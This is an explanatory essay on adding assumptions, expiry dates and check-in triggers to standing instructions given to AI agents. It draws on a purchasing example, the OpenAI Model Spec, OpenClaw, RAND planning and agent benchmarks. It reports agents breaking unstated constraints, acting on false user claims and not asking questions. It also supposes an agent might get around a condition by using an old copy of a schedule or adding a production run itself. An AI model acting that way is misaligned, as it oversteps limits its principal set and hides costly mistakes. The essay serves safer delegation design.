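# Declaring assumptions, expiry conditions and check-in triggers in standing instructions to AI agents

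## Standing instructions and the assumptions behind them

A standing instruction governs an agent's actions repeatedly, or over a period, without a new request each time. "Forward anything from the tax office to my accountant" is a standing instruction, unlike "translate this letter", which applies only once. An AI agent is software built around a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages, running programs or placing orders, as well as produce text. The principal is the person or organisation that issues the instruction and on whose behalf the agent acts.

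When a principal makes a single request, the agent acts on it almost immediately. Whatever the principal assumed was probably true a minute ago, and they are still paying attention when the result comes back. With a standing instruction, the principal decides once, and the agent acts on that decision weeks or months later, at times the principal did not pick and may never hear about.

Every instruction depends on assumptions, stated or not, that must be true for it to serve the principal's purpose. The assumptions behind a standing instruction have more time to become false than those behind a single request. A human assistant would often hear about a change from a colleague or in a staff meeting, but an AI agent has only the information in its inputs.

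### A purchasing agent

On 1 March, a manager at a small manufacturer tells an AI purchasing agent to order 500 units of a part from one supplier whenever stock falls below 200, spending at most $10,000 a week. The instruction is careful by ordinary standards because it sets a stock threshold, names a supplier and caps spending.

It also depends on the assumptions that the company still makes the product that uses the part, that the current design still calls for the part, that the stock count in the database matches what is on the shelf, and that the supplier is still a sensible choice. The manager probably didn't think about any of these on 1 March, but would agree to them all if asked.

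Some of these assumptions make a noise when they fail. If the supplier goes out of business, the order bounces and the agent has an error to report. If the price rises above $20, then 500 units cost more than $10,000 and the cap blocks the purchase. (The manager set the cap to limit spending, but it happens to guard an assumption about the price as well.)

Suppose that on 10 May the company decides to discontinue the product. The factory finishes what it has started, and in early June the last production run takes the stock from 260 units to 150. Because 150 is below 200, the agent orders 500 more at $18 each. The supplier confirms, the parts arrive, and the invoice for $9,000 matches the order. Nothing in the instruction would reveal a problem, but the company now owns 650 parts it has no use for. If the warehouse scraps them in July and sets the count to zero, the agent will buy another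 500. The weekly cap limits how fast the agent spends money but not the total it can spend.

This is a silently false assumption, meaning one that is or has become false without the principal or the agent noticing. Such assumptions can arise without much carelessness. The people who discontinued the product had no reason to think about a purchasing agent. The manager may even have been in the meeting and missed the connection because the ordering had run without trouble since March. The agent had data about stock and prices, but none about product plans.

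### The frame problem and the qualification problem

AI researchers faced a version of this problem long before today's AI agents existed. Much early work aimed to build a program that stored its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduced from them what to do. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove, in such a logic, that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They could not complete the proof because the premises did not establish that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book, or that the other person was still at home.

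They could fill the gap by adding these facts as an extra hypothesis, but with *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, they might have to write *m* × *n* statements that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. Twenty actions and a hundred facts could require 2,000 statements. This is the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action or event leaves unchanged without spelling all of it out.

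One remedy they sketched was to describe each action by the facts it changes and presume that everything else stays the same. The purchasing agent in effect does this. The company was making the product on 1 March, and because no later input contradicts that, the agent behaves as if it still is. The presumption is reasonable, and little would get done without it. But the manager's case is harder than the telephone call in one respect. The logician knows which actions occur and has to work out what each leaves unchanged, whereas the agent never learned of a decision other people made, so being good at reasoning about the decision's effects wouldn't help it.

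McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) describes the companion difficulty, the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. Crossing a river by rowboat requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. You can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy imagines posing a river-crossing puzzle to an inventive dunce, who objects that the boat might leak and, once McCarthy rules that out, that a sea monster might swallow it.

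McCarthy's answer was to let a program assume that the boat will work unless something prevents it, and conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If the program is then told that the boat leaks, it must withdraw its conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. McCarthy noted that a puzzle comes with a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common sense supply. Without that convention, as at a real river, the conclusion is a hypothesis that is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. The program might carry out a plan based on that hypothesis immediately, or first look for further facts that would change the plan.

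The manager's instruction has the agent do the former. It also changes what counts as success. McCarthy's preconditions are those an action needs in order to work. The June order went through, but the purchase wasn't worth making, and the conditions that make a purchase worthwhile depend on what the manager wanted the parts for. Nobody can write down all of those conditions either, so the practical question is how much a few well-chosen additions can help.

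### Three additions to the instruction

A validity condition is a stated condition that must hold for the instruction to remain in force, such as "only while further production runs of the product are on the schedule". It works if the principal thought of the assumption and the agent can check whether it still holds. An expiry is a time after which the instruction lapses unless the principal renews it, such as "until 31 May". It needs a clock that actually stops the agent and a principal who reconsiders the instruction when the date comes, but nobody has to foresee what will change. A check-in trigger is an observable event or threshold at which the agent must pause and consult the principal, such as "ask me first if production used fewer than 100 units in the past four weeks". It needs a signal that changes when the assumption fails and a person who answers the agent.

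Some of them would have worked better than others in June. The last run had finished, so the schedule would have been empty and the validity condition would have blocked the order. The expiry would have referred the order to the manager three weeks after the decision to discontinue, when they had at least a fair chance of remembering it. The check-in trigger would have missed the June order, because the last run had just used 110 units, but it would have caught the July order.

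### OpenClaw's standing orders

People who set up agents today do not necessarily get any prompting to write such things down. OpenClaw is open-source software with which people run AI agents of their own, and its documentation includes a guide to standing instructions. In OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, an order gives the agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined program of work. The owner writes it into a text file that the software loads at the start of every session. Each program has four fields:

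- scope, meaning what the agent may do
- triggers, meaning when it should do it
- approval gates, meaning what needs a person's sign-off first
- escalation rules, meaning when to stop and ask for help

The format has no field for assumptions or an expiry date. The manager's instruction fits it: the scope is to order 500 units from the named supplier, and the trigger is stock below 200. The agent can spend up to $10,000 a week without approval, and it escalates if the supplier rejects the order. The manager could fill in every field on 1 March without thinking about the product.

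In OpenClaw's format, a trigger is a schedule, event or condition that starts work, such as Friday at 4 PM or the arrival of a new data file. A check-in trigger instead halts work until the principal has answered. The format's nearest equivalents to this are its approval gates and escalation rules. In the sample rules, a finance agent alerts its owner at once to any single item over $500 and asks about transactions it cannot recognise. A monitoring agent restarts a failed service by itself but escalates if the restart fails twice. A reporting agent flags figures more than two standard deviations from the norm. These rules cover failures and unusual figures, so they don't cover the June order, which has the same supplier, quantity and price as the orders before it.

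Time does come into the guide, but it works in the opposite direction from an expiry. In a sample program for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. OpenClaw's general advice is likewise to start with narrow authority and widen it as trust builds. That makes sense as far as the agent's competence goes, since a month of decent posts is evidence about the agent. It is no evidence about whether the facts behind the order still hold, and those become less certain with every month that passes. (A sample scheduling command also sets a timeout of 300 seconds, but that limits a single run of the job and leaves the order in place.)

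OpenClaw calls the orders "living documents" and tells owners to update them as their needs change. It also recommends reading the agent's logs every week to verify that the agent is following its orders, but in June the purchasing agent was following them. The better safeguard is probably the requirement that the agent report what it did and what it verified after each task. A manager who reads "500 units ordered" in June might well spot the mistake. However, this requires the attention that the standing instruction was supposed to free up, and the report comes after the order has gone out. Since the file is plain text, an owner can add a line for assumptions and another for an end date, though nothing in the format suggests doing so.

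### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI asks for more, at least in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the relevant principle to 12 September 2025, when the company added rules for agents that act in the world. In the 27 October version of the spec, an agent may act on its own only within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money or data access it may use, and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

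OpenAI wants these scopes kept in a semi-structured record so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit them. It suggests the fields `allowed_tools`, `latest_time`, `max_cost`, `tool_constraints` and a free-text `additional_details`. It also requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the model must stop acting until the user confirms a new scope.

In the accompanying example, the assistant is asked to book everything for a business trip to London. It first proposes a scope: flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and all reservations complete within 24 hours. It also says it will assume the traveller prefers non-stop flights, and invites corrections. This declared assumption is about the traveller's taste, not a fact that might change later. The suggested record has no field for assumptions, so they would have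 to go under `additional_details`.

A deadline is easy to set for a trip because the trip ends on its own. The manager's instruction has no natural end, and the Spec gives no maximum length for the timer. A `latest_time` ten years away would technically satisfy the rule but protect nobody, so the benefit depends on the date chosen. The money field is also an imperfect fit, because the budget in the London example is a total and the manager set a weekly rate.

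OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most heavily on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the document around five values. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the new text, says that the London scope remains, with the same budget and the same 24 hours, and that the model still may not exceed its limits even when doing so would serve the user. The report does not mention the compulsory shutdown timer, so that rule is best treated as belonging to the October 2025 version.

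Two of the examples Clubic describes are closer to the manager's situation than the London trip is. In one, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, and one month the bank details change. The permission as worded covers the payment, but the model must stop, as if the user had written "provided the account still belongs to the supplier". In the other, a user has asked the model to keep them from ordering sweets on impulse. When they later request a chocolate cake, the model asks a question before ordering it, but it orders cupcakes for their child's class without asking, since that request has nothing to do with impulse.

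Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a case from the new text in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage on why literal obedience is not enough: it fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate." A product discontinued in May is such a case for an instruction written in March. The warning sign in the invoice example is easy to catch because it is printed on the document the agent is handling, whereas a stock count of 150 looks the same whether or not the company still makes the product.

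All of this concerns what OpenAI wants its models to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and a target, usually zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. The Spec describes the model, not the entire product. OpenAI repeated in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A rule that every scope must have a timer is therefore not evidence that any particular product stores a `latest_time` and stops when that time passes.

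If the end date appears only in the model's instructions, whether the June order goes through depends on the model checking the date and acting on it. If the platform stores the date, ordinary software can refuse the order whatever the model does. OpenClaw already uses ordinary software to start scheduled work, but its sample schedule for sorting an inbox has no end date, so it runs at 8 AM every weekday whether or not the instruction behind it still makes sense.

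## Finding the assumptions worth stating

A one-line validity condition would have blocked the June order. But to write it on 1 March, the manager would have had to notice that the instruction depended on the product's future, which is easy to miss when setting a stock threshold. Military planners face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Around 1990, RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed a procedure to address it while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead.

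### Assumption-Based Planning

The Army had been planning for a likely future projected from current trends, which stopped making sense when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start with an existing plan and work out what it takes for granted. They define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" on which an organisation's current operations or plans depend. They deliberately left certainty out of the definition because people argue about which of their beliefs are facts. "The company makes this product" was a fact on 1 March, but the instruction relied on it still being true in June, which was a forecast.

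Any plan has a great many assumptions in this sense, so RAND's planners sort them. They first suppose that an assumption is false and check whether the plan would have to change significantly. An assumption can fail this test even when its subject matters. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but the assumption that it would do so failed because its operations would have stayed the same without them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work passed because the plan depended on them. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed such assumptions "load-bearing", which is harder to confuse with the everyday sense of "important".

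The next test is whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event would make it fail within the planning time horizon (the furthest date the plan considers). The definition needs a horizon because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough period. Dewar gives the example of a plan to take someone to dinner. The assumption that the other person is free on Friday is load-bearing whoever they are, but it is vulnerable for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

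An assumption is worth stating if it could fail, even if no one expects it to. The Army once assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways that assumption could have failed, including an invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave and the disappearance of the threat. The threat did disappear, though planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

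### The purchasing agent's assumptions

Suppose that the manager expects the instruction to run for six months, that 200 units last the factory about a month, and that deliveries take a week. The table applies both tests to nine assumptions behind the instruction.

| Assumption | If it were false, would the manager change the instruction? | Could it plausibly fail within six months? |
|---|---|---|
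| The company still makes the product | Yes, by stopping the orders | Yes, management can drop a product |
| The design still uses this part | Yes, by ordering a different part | Yes, engineers revise designs |
| The stock count matches the shelf | Yes, by requiring a recount first | Yes, people misplace and miscount parts |
| The supplier is still a sensible choice | Yes, by naming another | Yes, quality can slip |
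| 200 units last until a delivery arrives | Yes, by raising the threshold | Hardly, with three weeks to spare |
| The company can afford the orders | Yes, by cutting the quantity | No, it has the cash in hand |
| Nobody else in the company buys the part | Yes, by splitting the orders | No, only this department can buy it |
| The price stays near $18 | No, the cap already blocks orders above $20 a unit | Yes |
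| The same salesperson handles the account | No | Yes |

The first four assumptions pass both tests. The price, which is probably what the manager worried about most on 1 March, can be left out because the instruction already deals with it. If the instruction ran for only two weeks and no redesign was under way, the manager could also cross off the second row.

Neither test covers whether anyone would notice if an assumption failed, which matters a lot for a standing instruction. Workers on the factory floor would notice bad parts from the supplier, and the next stocktake would reveal a wrong stock count. But nothing the agent reads would show that the product had been discontinued or its design changed. If the manager has the patience to declare only two assumptions, they should be that the product is still being made and that its design is the same.

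Knowing what happened in May also makes it easy to write "yes" in the top right-hand cell. On 1 March the manager might well have thought the product safe. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to err on the side of keeping assumptions, and to shorten the list only if it becomes unmanageable (2,000 is "clearly too many"). In that case, planners should drop the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure. This is good advice for an army with a planning staff, but a manager who declares twenty assumptions for one part is unlikely to do the same for the next.

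The method then defines signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for the assumptions that remain. Signposts are events or thresholds to watch for. Shaping actions are meant to keep an assumption true, such as recounting stock every month so that the stock figure stays accurate. Hedging actions prepare for an assumption to fail, such as arranging a right to return unused parts.

### Assumptions nobody has thought of

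The tests only sort assumptions that have already been listed, and the most dangerous one may not be among them. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They printed nine as examples and considered only the implicit ones among them arguably important.

Implicit assumptions can be unrecognised or suppressed. The draft relied, without its writers realising it, on having long-range weapons at least equal to any enemy's. It also assumed that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which RAND classes as a suppressed assumption. Similarly, everyone in a company may know that a product is selling badly while nobody wants to put it in writing. Prompting helps people state an unrecognised assumption, but they need privacy or permission to state a suppressed one. RAND takes no position on whether suppressed assumptions should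 stay suppressed, and suggests reviewing them in private if necessary. Instructions in a shared file are not private, so an end date such as "until 31 May" has an advantage over a validity condition there because it offends nobody.

RAND's planners look for unrecognised assumptions in a plan's choices. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could sensibly do the opposite and must have had a reason not to. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, since no army would set out to produce the worst. The quantity is one of several choices in the manager's instruction. Ordering 500 units is right only if the factory will use 500 more, which takes about ten weeks at the usual rate. The instruction therefore assumes that the company will keep making the product for at least another ten weeks after every order. The manager could have identified this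 assumption on 1 March without knowing what management would decide in May.

RAND also gave a questionnaire to 16 experts, 14 of whom finished all three rounds. It asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and now had to say what the Army's missions were. Before answering, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought could matter, without requiring them to predict anything. A manager could imagine coming back after six months away and having to approve the next order, then write down what they would ask first, with "Do we still make this?" probably near the top.

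Someone else may notice a missing assumption sooner. Dewar recommends showing people the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts a fresh reader to add one. He reports finding some of the most critical assumptions this way. In the purchasing case, the best reader would have been someone in product planning. That person had no reason to think of the purchasing agent in May, but would have had one if they had read in March that the agent's orders depended on the product.

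### The premortem

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes another way to draw out what people have missed or kept to themselves. A team assumes that its project has already failed and then explains why. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the technique, each member first writes down reasons alone, including those they would usually be too polite to mention. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until all are recorded. In one of Klein's examples, a research team discovered that it had no time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had mentioned the problem in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. For the purchasing agent, the manager would imagine that it is September and that the agent has wasted thousands of dollars by following the instruction exactly.

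The usual evidence for the premortem is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein presents this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes. But as *The premortem* points out, the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra ones were useful.

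Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the whole technique. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. Once the students had proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is welcome if the plan is bad, but these results measure only confidence, so they don't show whether the students had found the plan's actual weaknesses.

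In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) replicated the drop in confidence with 53 students and a plan for responding to a university security breach. The premortem group lost more confidence than a group that did an unrelated task or one that imagined success (*d* = 0.81, a large effect). In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between premortems done alone and in groups. This is mildly encouraging for a manager working alone, though such a small sample could easily miss a difference.

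A 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues comes closer to what a principal needs to know. *The premortem* reports that the study divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan, for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could compare the teams' lists with the surprises that had occurred. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and did better at finding the real surprises. However, the study tested only one scenario, and few people will spend 45 minutes looking for risks in an order for parts.

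People doing a premortem can also miss causes of failure, or identify one and not act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that they tend to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and overlook their own part in it. This bias may do little harm in a search for background assumptions, since most of them concern the outside world. But it would make managers more likely to fail to notice flaws in their own wording, such as a weekly cap with no limit on the total. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members, who came up with an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Excessive complexity was a common reason, yet few teams simplified their designs.

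Assumption-Based Planning as a whole has weaker support. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. Following one plan over the years wouldn't prove it either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and call it a success on that measure. Dewar's book adds cases, including one from late 2000, when his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming endless economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Cases like this show that outsiders can find assumptions that planners have missed, but not how many the outsiders missed too.

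Standing instructions would be much easier to study than thirty-year plans. A company with several hundred of them could declare the assumptions behind a random half, then count after six months how many in each half had gone wrong without anyone noticing. That would provide the parallel plan RAND lacked, with little effort, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### Reading the assumptions back

The agent can also help find assumptions. In the London trip example from the Model Spec, the user doesn't mention a budget, a deadline or non-stop flights, and the assistant fills in all three when it reads back its plan. It introduces only the flight preference with "I'll assume", but all three are guesses, and the user can correct them before they cause problems.

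OpenAI wants such an exchange to settle the most important uncertainties about the user's goals without needless confirmations, since people who must approve every trivial step may get used to approving everything. The London list still omits the most important assumption, that the meetings will take place. This omission hardly matters when the assistant finishes booking within a day. If the purchasing agent answered in the same way, it would repeat the part, the quantity, the supplier and the cap, and the manager would approve all of it.

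A more useful read-back would begin, "I'll assume you go on making the product that uses this part, and I have no way of checking." The manager can ask for this directly by telling the agent, before it starts, to name up to five things that would make these orders a mistake and to say which of them it can't check. The limit is there because a language model can raise far-fetched objections, such as sea monsters, as readily as McCarthy's dunce.

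### How agents handle gaps in a task

Unless instructed to, agents do not reliably point out that a request is vague. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the reactions of research agents to vague requests into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed. Stating an assumption and proceeding is often fine for a written report, because the reader sees the assumption along with the result. For a purchase, stating the assumption helps only if somebody reads it before the agent places the order.

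*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how often three models, now about a year old, asked the user anything. Each ran 100 sessions of simulated office work with some necessary information missing and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. That is late for standing instructions, because a principal who has handed over a task and left may be hard to reach by then.

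*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of missing information depends heavily on what kind is missing. The study rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. It then tested five models in four harnesses, including OpenClaw, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that manages a model's tools and context. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0, because agents finished the tasks while breaking rules that were stated unclearly or not at all.

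The second of these resembles the June order, in which everything looks finished and nothing prompts a question. Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. Wherever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. By this estimate, answers would have allowed agents to complete much of the unfinished work but would have left most of the constraint violations. Waiting for the agent to ask is therefore a poor way to discover an unstated condition, at least with these systems. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a principal's choice of harness may affect this more than the choice of model.

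An agent can be aware of an assumption and still not raise it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turned written engineering briefs into specifications for design software and labelled the values it had assumed. When allowed to ask about the labelled items, it did not. When given more freedom to ask, it asked 45 questions about briefs that already stated everything. Its notes were also a poor guide to which specifications were wrong. They mentioned an assumption in five of six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of 41 correct ones, so an engineer who followed up every mention would have checked 24 specifications to find five errors. The paper suggests requiring the agent to resolve specified items before release, but does not test this.

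Training can improve the questions an agent asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about things that affect a programming task and that the user is likely to know. It matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The users were simulated, and they answered before work began. Answers given that early can cover current facts, such as which product a part is for, but not what management will decide later.

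Stating an assumption can make an agent more careful, even if the principal is wrong about it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 27 older agents requests such as deleting a folder whose record showed that it contained one item. The agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user made no comment, but in only 28% when the user falsely added "It is empty". When the claim was true, adding it raised the rate from 83% to 95%, so the sentence gave the agents something to check rather than making them less willing to act in general.

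Another kind of claim had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues asked 18 older agents to cancel a customer's flight reservation when the search result displayed one reservation but gave a total of two. The agents cancelled the displayed reservation in 65% of runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one. The folder's contents were part of the record the agent was about to delete, whereas the second reservation was a separate record that it had to open. The older agents may have taken the user's word as a reason not to look for that record.

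The newest Claude and GPT models did much better. They never acted on a false claim that a record was empty, and they always opened the second reservation when the search's match count included it. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they cancelled that reservation in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when there really was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this by being cleverer. If everything an agent can read looks the same whether an assumption is true or false, it is equally likely to act in both cases before it asks its first question. A purchasing agent told "we still make this product" can't check that against stock counts and prices, so it also needs access to something like the production schedule.

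## Turning an assumption into a condition the agent can check

A manager who writes "we still make this product" has stated the assumption but hasn't told the purchasing agent where to check it or what to do if it is false. To turn the assumption into a condition, the manager has to name a record the agent can read, say what it must contain, and say what happens if it contains something else. The manager also has to decide what the condition applies to.

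### Three places to attach a condition

A condition for starting an action, such as "before each order, check that the schedule has further runs of the product," no longer applies once the agent has placed the order. If the company drops the product the next day, the parts still arrive a week later.

A condition that must hold throughout an action also covers the week between ordering parts and their shipment: "if the schedule empties before the parts ship, cancel the order." This works only if the supplier accepts cancellations and the agent keeps checking the schedule. An agent that runs only when stock falls below 200 would not be running when it needed to cancel.

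The manager can also attach the condition to the instruction itself, as in "This instruction stands only while the schedule has further runs." If the schedule empties, the instruction lapses, and the agent must not order anything until the manager renews it. Strictly speaking, this is the only validity condition of the three, since the other two can block or cancel an order but leave the instruction in force.

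The choice matters most when a fact becomes false and then true again. Suppose the factory closes for three weeks in August and the planners clear the schedule. With a condition on each order, the agent buys nothing in August and resumes in September without bothering anyone. With a condition on the instruction, the instruction lapses and the manager has to renew it. Renewing it after a holiday is a nuisance, but the manager would want to if the company dropped the product in May and relaunched it in October with different parts. The condition therefore belongs on the instruction when its failure would make the manager reconsider the purchases, and on each order when the manager would only wait.

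### Conditional intentions

Philosophers make a similar distinction about intentions. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, takes an example from Mozart's opera: if Don Giovanni invites the statue to dinner, the statue will dine with him. This can be read in two ways. The condition is internal to the intention if the statue already intends to dine if invited, and external if the invitation would lead the statue to form the intention to dine.

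The difference matters even before anyone knows whether the condition will hold. Someone with an internally conditional intention must already prepare for it and avoid plans that would rule it out. In the same way, an agent told "if production is scheduled, order parts" still has work to do during the August closure, such as watching the stock and keeping the supplier's account open. An agent told "order parts, and this order stands only while production is scheduled" has nothing left to prepare for once the schedule empties. (The parallel is not exact. An external condition decides when an intention begins, and a validity condition decides when an instruction ends.)

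Ferrero also argues against treating "if C, do A" as the logician's material conditional, which is true whenever C is false or A happens. On that reading, a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive could fulfil the intention by killing the patient. Ferrero holds that when C can no longer hold, the intention is moot rather than fulfilled, and the person has to decide again what to do. A purchasing agent whose condition has failed therefore hasn't completed its task, and it needs to tell the manager.

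Some conditions make an action possible, while others restrict when a person wants it done. The schedule condition is of the second kind, because the agent can still place an order when the schedule is empty but shouldn't. An agent that mistook the empty schedule for an obstacle might try to get around it, perhaps by using an older copy or adding a production run itself. The agent should have permission to read the schedule but not to change it.

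When people come to believe that a condition holds, they usually stop thinking about it. In Ferrero's notation, an intention to "φ IF C" becomes "GIVEN C; φ", where φ is the action. C is still part of the intention, and anyone who learns that C is false must return to the conditional version. On Ludwig's account, as Ferrero describes it, settling the condition instead seems to produce a separate, unconditional intention. Whichever account is right about people, an agent should keep the condition as part of its intention. Otherwise, after reading the schedule in March, it would have no reason to read it again in June.

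They also disagree about unspoken conditions. Ferrero holds that nearly every ordinary intention has many of them, so the manager's intention to have the parts ordered would already have included "if we still make the product". Ludwig argues that the reasons for an intention should not be read into its content, and Gillessen, in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, finds the case for unspoken conditions unconvincing. The manager doesn't need to settle this, because even if the condition was part of the intention on 1 March, the agent received only a sentence about ordering 500 units.

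### When an agent may drop a goal

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, used formal logic to set out when an agent can give up a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition. In it, an agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* relative to a reason *q*:

(PGOAL *x p q*) = (BEL *x* ¬*p*) ∧ (GOAL *x* ◇*p*) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL *x p*) ∨ (BEL *x* □¬*p*) ∨ (BEL *x* ¬*q*)] (GOAL *x* ◇*p*))

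BEL means "believes", ◇ "at some point", □ "always from now on", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", and ∨ "or". The agent believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

Let *p* be "the warehouse has received 500 more units" and *q* be "the company makes the product". Without *q*, the agent can stop only when it believes that the parts have arrived or that they never will. Levesque and colleagues call this kind of commitment fanatical. If the company discontinues the product, neither condition is met, because the supplier will still sell the part. With *q*, the agent can also stop when it believes the company no longer makes the product.

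All three ways depend on what the agent believes, not on the facts. In the purchasing example, *q* became false on 10 May, but nothing led the agent to believe so, so by this definition the agent was right to keep the goal in June. Ferrero similarly says that a person who doesn't know an intention has become moot is still bound by it. The agent can also drop the goal while the factory runs out of parts, if it misreads the schedule and concludes that the product has gone.

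The last clause also leaves a gap when the agent is unsure about *q*. An agent that loses access to the schedule may have no belief about *q* either way, and it carries on because it doesn't believe that *q* is false. Replacing (BEL *x* ¬*q*) with ¬(BEL *x q*) would release the agent as soon as it stopped believing *q*. Levesque and colleagues reject a similar rule for teams because any uncertainty about a partner would then dissolve the agreement. In their example, one driver leads another home. If the second pulls over with engine trouble, the first might conclude that the second now knows the way, and drive on. A standing instruction that ended with every database outage would be just as fragile. It is better to add a separate rule that has the agent pause and ask when it is unsure about *q*.

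In their theory, a team member who privately learns that a shared goal is achieved or impossible must make this known to the others. The purchasing agent can't count on anyone to do that, so it needs a record to consult. (Levesque and colleagues also point out that *q* can include an expiry date.)

Repeated purchases raise another difficulty, because Singh showed that an agent in Cohen and Levesque's theory cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To have the goal of ringing an alarm, the agent must believe that it has not just rung the alarm, which is false right after the first ring. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) answers this objection by giving each action its own outcome. For instance, a lumberjack's second stroke is meant to make a deeper cut than the first.

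The June and July orders are likewise separate goals, each meant to make up a different shortage. If the manager attaches *q* only to the June goal, an agent that learns *q* is false will cancel that purchase but can still form a new goal in July. The manager therefore has to attach *q* to the instruction that generates the goals.

### Conditional delegation

An organisation can test the condition in an authorization system, the software that decides who may do what to which resource, instead of relying on the agent's beliefs. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents and distinguishes six types of delegation. These include full delegation, which has no limits; scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources; depth-bounded delegation, which limits how far an agent can pass its authority on to other agents; and group delegation, which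 needs the approval of several people.

The remaining two types are closest to what the manager needs. Conditional delegation gives an agent authority only when stated conditions hold. For example, an employee might let an email agent read their mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company's network. Temporal delegation is the special case where the condition concerns time, such as "for one hour".

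The system stores these permissions as links in a graph. A link from Bob to an agent lets the agent act for Bob, and Bob can attach a condition to the link. The system tests the condition each time the agent tries to act, and ignores the link if the condition fails. To open a folder, the agent needs an unbroken chain of links back to a person who may open it, plus an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the folder. If Bob sets his link to expire after an hour, the agent loses access at that point.

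Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can't get access without both the chain and the session. A failed condition therefore ends the agent's access, unless another valid route remains. If two managers have authorised the purchasing agent and only one has added the schedule condition, the agent can keep buying on the other's authority when that condition fails.

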